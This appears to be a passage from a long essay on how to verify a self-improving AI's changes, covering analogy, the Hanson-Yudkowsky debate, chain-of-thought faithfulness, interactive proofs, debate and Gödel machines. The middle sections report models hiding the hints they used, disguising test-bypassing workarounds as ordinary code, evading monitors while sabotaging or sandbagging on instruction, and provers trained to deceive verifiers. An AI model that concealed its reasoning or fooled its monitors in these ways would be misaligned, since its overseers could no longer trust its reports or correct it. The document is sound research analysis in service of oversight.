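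An argument that meets Bartha's conditions shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating. This limit is necessary because one condition is that nobody knows of a missing counterpart, which is easier to satisfy when less is known about the target. An AI with almost no information about how a change would affect it could therefore find many analogies that passed. Bartha acknowledges that deciding which features the connection depends on also takes judgment. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, an article in the journal *Dialogue*, terms such as "critical" remain ambiguous.

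### Local facts instead of general rules

Norton thinks conditions of this sort will never be complete, because each new one deals with some troublesome cases and leaves others to intuition. In his view, a fact about the particular cases justifies an analogy, without any need for a general rule, and people have to investigate that fact as they would any other.

Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo watched the boundary between light and dark move across the moon's surface. Bright points appeared ahead of it, grew, and eventually joined it, just as the rising sun on earth lights mountain tops before the plains below. According to Norton, the argument depends on the fact that straight rays of sunlight produce the moon's shadows, and the resemblance between the earth and the moon matters little. Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a head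 turning towards a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

The same fact let Galileo estimate the heights of the mountains. A ray that just grazes the moon at the boundary continues in a straight line to the peak it lights. Galileo took the moon's radius to be 1,000 miles and saw peaks light up about 100 miles beyond the boundary. The top of such a peak is about 1,005 miles from the moon's centre (√(1,000² + 100²)). He gave the height as more than four miles.

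An analogy can also hold for one conclusion and fail for another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. Their model predicts that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For uranium-238 the figure is 92²/238, or about 35.6, which is close enough to suggest that it should split fairly easily. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf judged the model by comparing its predictions with experiments rather than counting similarities and differences between nuclei and drops. They found that it predicted the limit for splitting well but put the energy levels of nuclei too far apart.

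Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but objects that people often use an analogy before they discover the fact Norton needs. Atoms emit light only at certain frequencies, and some nineteenth-century physicists suspected that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. Their only evidence that atoms behave this way was the analogy they were testing, which eventually failed. Similarly, a mathematician can see that the argument from rectangles to boxes is promising before finding the general theorem that covers both.

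In *Material Theory Responses*, his replies to critics, Norton maintains that any general pattern of inference works only where the facts suit it, so those facts, rather than the pattern, justify the inference. Once somebody has identified the relevant fact, a checker has something definite to examine, but the theory offers little help in finding that fact or in deciding what to do until it is found.

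### A rule that turns the analogy into a deduction

Davies and Russell describe a kind of fact that would justify an analogy completely. A person may have no idea what a 1982 Mustang in good condition costs but still know that a car's make, model, year and condition determine its price. They call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. If *F*(*x*) stands for the make, model, year and condition of car *x*, and *G*(*x*) for its price, the rule is:

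For all *x* and *y*, if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*).

Their own list of features also includes the design and the engine. A shorter version of the example looks like this:

| Feature | John's car | Bob's car |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Ford | Ford |
| Model | Mustang | Mustang |
| Year | 1982 | 1982 |
| Condition | Good | Good |
| Price | $3,500 | ? |

The cars match on all four features, so by the rule their prices are equal. John's car costs $3,500, so Bob's does too. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The argument about colour fails because nobody believes these four features determine a car's colour.

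When the further feature is either present or absent, the rule becomes "either everything with *P* has *Q*, or nothing with *P* has *Q*", or in symbols, ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*)) ∨ ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) → ¬*Q*(*x*)). The source has both *P* and *Q*, which rules out the second possibility, so everything with *P*, including the target, has *Q*.

Davies and Russell also require that the source contribute something to the argument. If someone already knew that every 1982 Mustang in good condition costs $3,500, she could work out the price of Bob's car without looking at John's, and the analogy would be redundant. The determination rule doesn't make it redundant, because the rule would also hold if both cars cost $900, so she still needs the price of John's car.

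Following a determination rule can mean passing over the case that looks most similar. In one of their examples, a program has to work out the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Giuseppe is also a six-foot man, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is a British woman, slightly shorter, who speaks English. The program has the rule that nationality determines native language, with an exception for the Swiss, so it picks Jill and answers "English" without having to compare Jack with everyone in its records to find the closest match.

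A determination rule can also distinguish the two analogies that the repair program might draw from its scheduler. Skipping a patch that has already failed on the same fault requires the rule that the patch and the fault together determine the test result, which holds if the test routine always gives the same result for the same code. Giving up on a fault after one failed patch would require the rule that the fault alone determines the result. That rule is false if one patch fails on a fault and another succeeds on it.

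The checker can therefore examine the choice of analogy without knowing how the program made it. It must confirm that the two cases match on the listed features and that the record of the source is accurate. The rule belongs to the trusted base unless the checker can establish it too. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that this analysis turns analogy into pure deduction. That may be a fault in a general account of analogy, but it is an advantage for checking.

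### How anyone could know the rule

The main objection is that someone still has to justify the determination rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of researchers who test a new drug on animals before giving it to people. They don't know every feature that affects how a body responds, and they run the tests partly to find reactions their theories failed to predict. The entry argues that finding a true determination rule for such a case would be at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

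Davies and Russell acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of acquiring rules, but they suggest four ways. The first is to deduce the rule from other knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a dealer takes every price from a list organised by make, model, year and condition can deduce that these features determine the dealer's prices. The second is to estimate from past cases how reliably the features determine the answer. The third is to collect many specific rules, such as the prices of particular models in particular years, and notice which features they all use. The fourth is to generalise from narrower determination rules, for instance from one for Fords and another for Toyotas to one for all cars.

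They also point out that people often know which factors matter before they know any of the answers. A newcomer to a school may not know who coaches any of its teams, but she knows that a student's team determines the student's coach. An expert may find it easier to list the factors behind a decision than to state a rule for every combination of them. The determination rule requires less knowledge than a complete theory, and the analogy isn't redundant because the source supplies the rest.

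If the rule is learned from past cases, the limits of sampling apply again. A checker could draw pairs of cars that match on all four features and compare their prices. If 300 independently drawn pairs all agreed, the checker could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of such pairs disagree. The rule might still have exceptions, so the conclusion about Bob's car would be very probable but not certain. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) defines a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity.

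A longer feature list is less likely to leave out something important, such as mileage, but fewer cars will match on every item. If the list includes the number plate, the rule has no exceptions because no two cars match. A gate that accepted any determination rule without a known exception would accept this one, so it should also check how many matching pairs people have compared.

The reply to the objection is therefore fairly strong for used cars, which are plentiful and have recorded prices. It is much weaker for a new drug, or for a self-modification unlike any the system has made before.

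### Analogies that suggest and analogies that support

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that he was right. He used the analogy only to choose what to test, so the tests would have supported the conclusion just as well if the analogy had been poor.

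Other analogies have to support the conclusion on their own. The Moche, a people of ancient Peru, made clay pots with odd marks on their necks. Potters there today use such marks to identify their own work when several of them share a kiln, and archaeologists have inferred that the Moche marks probably served the same purpose. Nobody can ask the Moche potters, so the analogy may be the only available evidence, although archaeologists disagree about that. If it is, anyone who accepts the conclusion needs a reason to trust the analogy.

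In Reichenbach's terms, Schaumann used an analogy for discovery, while the archaeologists used one for justification. A self-improving AI can use any analogy to suggest changes, as long as an independent check establishes everything it then relies on. The repair program's remark about its scheduler is harmless because a proof supports the skipping rule. If a bad change could pass the check by luck, though, the risk grows with the number of suggestions the AI tries.

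Many cases fall between these two. Suppose an AI tests a revision on a random sample of last month's requests and concludes that the revision will work next month. That conclusion relies on an analogy between last month's requests and next month's, so the checker needs grounds for accepting the analogy as well as the test result.

### Which past events resemble self-improving AI?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Because they had no such AI to examine, much of the early argument was about which past events to compare it with. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts.

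Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had a great head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson thought it failed because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI mind, or a small team of them, should do any better.

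Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart's mouse astonishing. He thought the rise of human brains was a better precedent and even farming was too modest. He based this on what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly the things a competitor produces become resources for further work or change its own structure. He thought that recursivity, along with the way early wins can make later ones easier, explained why human brains succeeded and why Engelbart's team didn't take over.

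Hanson also grouped AI with earlier "singularities", which he had tried to define as sudden increases in growth. Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), replied that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI very nearly assumes the conclusion. He distinguished grouping things by how similar they look from grouping them by how they work. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what a chemical in it does to nerves and muscles. The second prediction can be made without ever having seen anyone drink hemlock.

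In the comments, Hanson answered that his categories came from research on economic growth and weren't an arbitrary list of past events. Thousands of researchers had tested these ideas over decades on systems he considered similar. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own category, "optimization process", was also very broad.

Both men could claim to meet Hesse's causal requirement, because each described a mechanism. They disagreed about whether recursivity made an essential difference, and her conditions provide no way to decide that. Both arguments would probably meet Bartha's conditions, since two incompatible conclusions can both be worth investigating. Norton would look to the facts about how an AI improves itself, but in 2008 nobody could observe one doing so.

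The determination rule locates the disagreement more precisely. Hanson's published list has fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, such as differences in resources, leaks of information and shared standards. Yudkowsky, who had suggested some of them, accepted Hanson's factors but wanted to add recursivity. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason to think that AIs gain more from early wins than human teams with tools do. If recursivity belongs on the list and AI has far more of it than Engelbart's team had, the two cases don't match, and we can't use the rule to predict anything about AI from Engelbart's failure. If recursivity doesn't belong, Engelbart's team might be a useful source, but only if it matches AI on the other factors.

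There were too few historical cases to settle which list was right. Even if each of the fifteen factors were a yes or no, they would allow 32,768 combinations. By Hanson's count, tools that improve one another had substantially changed the growth of the world economy no more than three times. The two men had no agreed way to check whether Engelbart's case was the right one to reason from, although anyone could check what had happened to his funding.

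A self-improving AI with thousands of recorded changes would have far more precedents than Hanson and Yudkowsky had. If it kept its changes small, more of them would match an earlier change on every recorded feature. But a feature that first appears in the new version has no precedent, and the records may have no field for it.

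## Reasons given in words

When a self-improving AI proposes a change with no precedent or certificate, it can still argue for the change in prose, as language models readily do. A "reasoning model" writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call its chain of thought, before it answers, and it may then give the user a shorter explanation. A reader can ask whether this text is a good argument and whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

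### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when a researcher asks again and adds a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The researcher can repeat this over many questions to establish that the note causes such switches, then count how often the chain of thought mentions the note.

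Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises their results, saying that a model's answer could change when a wrong answer was suggested or the options were reordered, but its stated reasoning never reflected the change. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some later models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using one.

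Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler. If an added mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The results varied considerably between models and tasks.

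In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by giving them hints. Some hints were innocent, like a professor's opinion. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer was A. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the message about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

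Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to describe it better. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, and in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a model sees a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer and writes a long argument for that answer.

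These figures depend heavily on the hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set and found that R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic points out that its quizzes were easy enough for the models to answer without writing any reasoning. On a problem that takes many written steps to solve, a model may be unable to leave out the steps that mattered.

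Some researchers also object to measuring faithfulness by counting how often the reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A chain of thought can be accurate but incomplete, as a person's account of a decision usually is. But an omission can matter a great deal to someone reading the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model did and why.

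OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitorability has fallen. In the tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many others it correctly clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every case.

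Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. On several tasks, the gap nearly disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. It remained on health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. In its chain of thought on those questions, Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the patient's opinion, although its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. On coding tasks that were impossible without cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

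OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, the older GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the still older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one test, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" but was told to think about anything else. It filled its chain of thought with a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and then answered correctly, so that text clearly didn't produce the answer.

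OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes got past monitors when OpenAI told it to hide sabotage or underperform on purpose. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The overview still concludes that people need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

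### A valid argument and a true report

Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime and includes a note saying it isn't. The model replies that 8,051 isn't prime because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the note decided the answer, the reply misstates where the answer came from, but the factorization still proves it. If the model had replied "because the note said so", it would have reported the source accurately but given no more support for the answer than the note did.

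A checker needs only a good argument to accept a single conclusion, provided it can confirm the premises and follow every step. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish a legible solution, whose correctness a reader can verify, from an explanation of how the model reasoned, whether or not that reasoning was correct. They consider correctness more important when the stakes are high.

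The cause of a model's correct answers matters when someone wants to rely on its later ones. After confirming a hundred of the model's arguments, a checker might want to accept the next one without reading it. This is reasonable only if whatever produced the first hundred answers will also work on the next. If the model relied on notes, the hundred successes show that the notes were right, and the model may go wrong as soon as a note is wrong.

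How a model arrived at an argument also matters when the checker can't follow all of it. A model that starts from an answer and then writes whatever supports it can argue as fluently for a false answer as for a true one, so a plausible argument from it is weaker evidence than the same argument from a model that used it to find the answer. If a gate can fully check the argument for one self-change, the chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful, but people deciding whether to supervise the next thousand changes less closely need to know what is driving the AI's choices.

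### Questions that expose a cheater

A checker weaker than the system it is checking often can't follow the whole argument, but it may be able to ask questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can't ask for clarification. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, defined interactive proofs, which let the checker ask questions. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has limited time and can toss coins. Under the definition in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), the checker must almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover and almost always reject a false claim from any prover.

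A standard example uses networks of points joined by lines. Two networks have the same shape if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that they have the same shape by supplying the new names. To show that the shapes differ, it must establish that no renaming works, and no known kind of certificate for this is always short.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check whether two networks have different shapes by questioning a prover. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renames its points at random, and shows the prover only the result. The prover must then say which network it came from. If the shapes differ, the result matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which.

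For example, suppose both networks have points 1, 2, 3 and 4. One is a path, with lines joining 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. The other is a star, with lines joining 1 to each of the other points. Renaming doesn't change how many lines meet at a point, so the prover always answers correctly by saying "star" if some point has three lines and "path" otherwise.

Now suppose a cheating prover claims that this path differs in shape from a network whose lines join 2 to 4, 4 to 1 and 1 to 3, which is also a path. There are twelve different paths on four named points, and a random renaming is equally likely to produce any of them, whichever network the checker started from. The prover can only guess which network the checker used, so it fails half the time. If the checker repeats the question with new coin tosses, the prover gets through *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand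 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for twenty.

This limit is a theorem, as it is for the Miller–Rabin test. It holds for every pair of networks and every possible cheater, so the checker doesn't need to know how the prover works. But the checker must keep its coin tosses secret, because a cheater who knew them would pass every round. A record of the questions and answers is therefore little evidence to anyone else, since the two parties could have arranged it beforehand. Easwaran raised the same difficulty about an author's list of random numbers.

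*State of the Art Report* (2023) notes Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include showing that a problem has no solution, such as that the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid colouring, so a checker could in principle confirm the answer without reading the 200-terabyte proof. However, the prover may need an enormous amount of computation, and the claim has to be mathematically precise. Checking the claim that a new training method won't change an AI's goals would first require a formal definition of those goals.

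### Checkers who make mistakes

The definition of an interactive proof assumes that the checker carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces this checker with a person who questions a language model and sometimes gets a check wrong. Asking for clarification can guide her, but a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. Given that chance and a limit on how often she errs, the paper's theorem bounds the probability that she ever accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses.

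More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If each round has a 99% chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim survives five rounds about 95% of the time, but a hundred rounds only about 37% of the time. The method therefore works best when each check is very likely to expose a false claim.

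In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements. If one of 100 requirements is violated, each test has a 1% chance of finding it. She would need about 300 independent tests for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas checking every requirement once would take only 100.

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check the product of two tables of numbers with much less work than multiplying them again. Suppose a model claims that the tables *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. The checker writes down a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For tables with 100 rows and columns, one round takes about 30,000 steps, while multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes about a million. A wrong *C* fails each round with a probability of at least one half, so it passes five independent rounds with a probability of at most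 1 in 32. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about mental effort, five rounds meet the researchers' error targets, but multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort does not.

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations, with a second language model in the person's place, so they did not measure how often people err. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The theorem is also hard to apply to an ordinary argument in prose, because usually nobody knows how likely a false conclusion is to survive a given question.

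### Debate

Another AI might make it easier to find the right question. In multi-prover proofs, the checker can test two provers against each other, as a detective does with two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that this lets a checker verify extremely long computations with very little communication. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

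*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems through debate than it could alone, provided that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

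Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can make an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factors. Its opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that the number is composite, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to identify a false claim, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a large enough number. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose unplanned in early experiments with debate.

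Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate probabilities. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At the last level, a person judges a simple claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

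Suppose the prover divides the possible values of the number's smaller factor into ten intervals. The estimator rates the number as almost certainly composite and gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty. These estimates are consistent because exactly one interval contains the factor. The prover can't identify that interval either, so it will probably pick an empty one, and the estimator's probability will be off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that interval into ten again, the error falls to about 0.01. Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover almost no reward, and it has already lost most of its starting reward, which depends on whether the estimator agrees with its original claim.

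An honest prover's argument must be stable as well as correct, because the estimator can attack it by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ*ε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a deduction with ten essential steps, an error in any step is enough to ruin the conclusion, so *ρ* is 10.

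For an argument with *d* levels, an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. Against a suitable estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most that same amount times its probability of answering correctly, plus a small allowance *η*. The estimator's computation is limited relative to the prover's, but the limit grows with 1/*η*², and the bound is useful only if *η* is smaller than the honest payoff. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, the honest payoff is 1/4,096, so 1/*η*² must exceed about 17 million. For a long deduction in which every step is essential, the limit exceeds the computation needed to check the whole argument.

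The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence than for proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable, because people should distrust an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. The bound on dishonest provers is an average over a range of questions, so it doesn't rule out a successful lie about one particular self-change. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

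The experiments on debate so far are encouraging but limited. Zhang and colleagues cite several in which judges were more accurate when they heard two debaters than when they heard a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Kirchner and colleagues point out that these experiments mainly used questions about fictional stories, in which the debaters could quote a text the judge hadn't read, so they knew more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better. An earlier experiment with human debates found no benefit for judges who had little time. In another experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for any protocol that ends with a person judging one small claim.

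### Training for legible solutions

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker checker could judge. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and alternated between training two models. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, but these had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role.

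Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people working under time pressure, who became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. For a person without the verifier's help, the training therefore made correct solutions easier to accept but deliberate deception harder to detect, and in practice a checker doesn't know whether a prover is being helpful or sneaky.

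Training for legibility also limited accuracy. Training the prover only for correctness gave the highest accuracy, but its solutions looked very different from human ones and people found them hard to evaluate. Training it to be checkable kept its solutions readable but improved its accuracy less, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The gap narrowed in later rounds but did not close. If a self-improving AI keeps whichever version gets the most answers right, its reasons will tend to become harder to check unless its developers also select for legibility.

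Their theorem links a stable outcome of this game to a verifier that never makes a mistake, but it assumes that the provers can be any functions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the trained models. The definition also considers only deceivers from the same family of models as the helpful prover, but a self-improving AI may build a successor of a different kind.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the risk of a faulty learned verifier by specifying the verifier in advance and training only the prover. They trained a model to compute the largest common divisor of two numbers and to prove its answer correct. The core of such a proof can be an equation like the one that showed 97 to be the largest common divisor of 8,051 and 194. According to lecture slides from MIT, such "self-proving" models can learn by imitating records of successful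 proofs or by reinforcement from the verifier's decisions.

The guarantee is stronger than Kirchner's because it covers every input and every model. However badly training goes, the verifier rejects wrong answers, except for a small chance of error that its design allows. Training affects only how many correct answers the model can prove, and Amit and colleagues show that their training succeeds only under certain assumptions. The main obstacle is writing the verifier, which is possible for common divisors, but nobody knows how to do it for most arguments in prose.

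In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems and grade their own attempts, using the known answers to reward both. Their smallest model graded 74.5% of its attempts correctly, compared with 26.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. But the largest model solved only 42.9% of the test problems on average and the smaller ones solved fewer, so a grader that rejected every attempt by the smallest model would have been right more than half the time. When the two larger models made four attempts at each problem, using their grades to choose an answer beat a majority vote by only 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points.

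*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared how well models judged their own proofs and each other's. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of o3's. o3's proofs probably weren't just harder to judge, since Gemini judged them more accurately than o3 did. A different model can therefore be better at checking a proof than the model that wrote it.

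## Self-changes accepted only with a proof

If a gate requires a formal proof, a short program can check the proof line by line, and no one has to judge a prose argument. The best-known design that applies this to self-improvement is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

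### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, while the proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the machine's own code. The machine has a single life, divided into steps. It aims to maximise its utility, which is usually the expected total reward from the present step until the end of its life.

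The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designers supply. These include the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, and others that describe the machine and its surroundings:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | Unless a jump is due, the counter marking the current place in the program goes up by one |
| Reward | What counts as reward, and what actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
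| Environment | What the designers assume about the outside world | Inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a stated set |
| Initial state | The starting memory, including the machine's own code | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for expected total reward |

The machine can hold a complete description of its own code without an infinite regress, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

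Only six instructions can operate on a proof: add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line to save space, store a candidate rewrite, check whether the proof has reached its goal, and copy part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a timestamped fact. The last instruction allows the machine to determine a program's output by running it instead of deriving the output from the axioms. Because nothing else can write to the proof, it never contains an invalid step.

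The proof has to end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. For some step *t* in the near future, it states that

utility if the machine switches to the rewrite at *t* > utility if it does not switch at *t*.

If enough time is left before *t*, the machine waits until *t* and then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything except the hardware's own variables.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite accepted this way is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching to it is worth more than continuing to search. The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite the machine would have found later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 10 units of reward a day. It has found a rewrite that would earn 12 a day, and if it kept searching, after 20 days it would find one that earns 20 a day. Waiting is worth 20 × 10 + 80 × 20 = 1,800. If the first rewrite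 deletes the proof searcher, switching is worth only 100 × 12 = 1,200, so the target theorem is false. If the rewrite keeps the searcher running at the same speed, switching is worth 20 × 12 + 80 × 20 = 1,840, and the theorem is true.

An accepted rewrite is therefore better than waiting for this particular searcher to find something else, though it needn't be the best possible program. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true. Consistent axioms could still record a gain of 3 where the machine really loses 3, and the machine could use them to prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

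The same comparison protects the goal, because the machine has to evaluate any change to its utility function by its present utility function. If a rewrite assigned enormous rewards for nothing, the machine would then pursue those rewards, and it would usually score badly by the present function.

### Any search method will do

Schmidhuber's searcher runs every possible proof-writing program in turn and gives shorter programs more time. He notes that designers could start with a different method. A neural network or a random number generator would work, because the six instructions accept only valid steps, whatever proposed them. A system that searches by guesswork can therefore meet a very strict verifiability requirement. A poor searcher makes waiting less valuable, which affects which target theorems are true, but no searcher can get a false one accepted if the axioms are true.

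Schmidhuber also prefers proof to testing because testing takes too long. To measure how much reward a way of behaving earns over a lifetime, the machine would have to spend its whole lifetime on it, so it could test only one. A proof may show which of two ways earns more in much less time, and the machine doesn't always need exact figures. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a routine will make up for the time spent installing the change, without calculating how much reward the faster routine will bring.

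Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and one reason is that searching for proofs takes so long. Suppose proof-writing programs are built from ten possible instructions. A program of 20 instructions then gets roughly one part in 10²⁰ of the searcher's time, so a proof that the program could write in a second would take about three trillion years to appear. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can improve its own searcher to remove such delays, but it has to find the proof for that first improvement with the original, slow searcher.

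Proof search has become less of an obstacle since then. In 2014 Hibbard observed in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AI's recent successes had come from moving from logic to statistical learning, which seemed to make proof-based agents outdated. Language models, themselves products of statistical learning, now write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, and one could search for the proofs that self-changes require.

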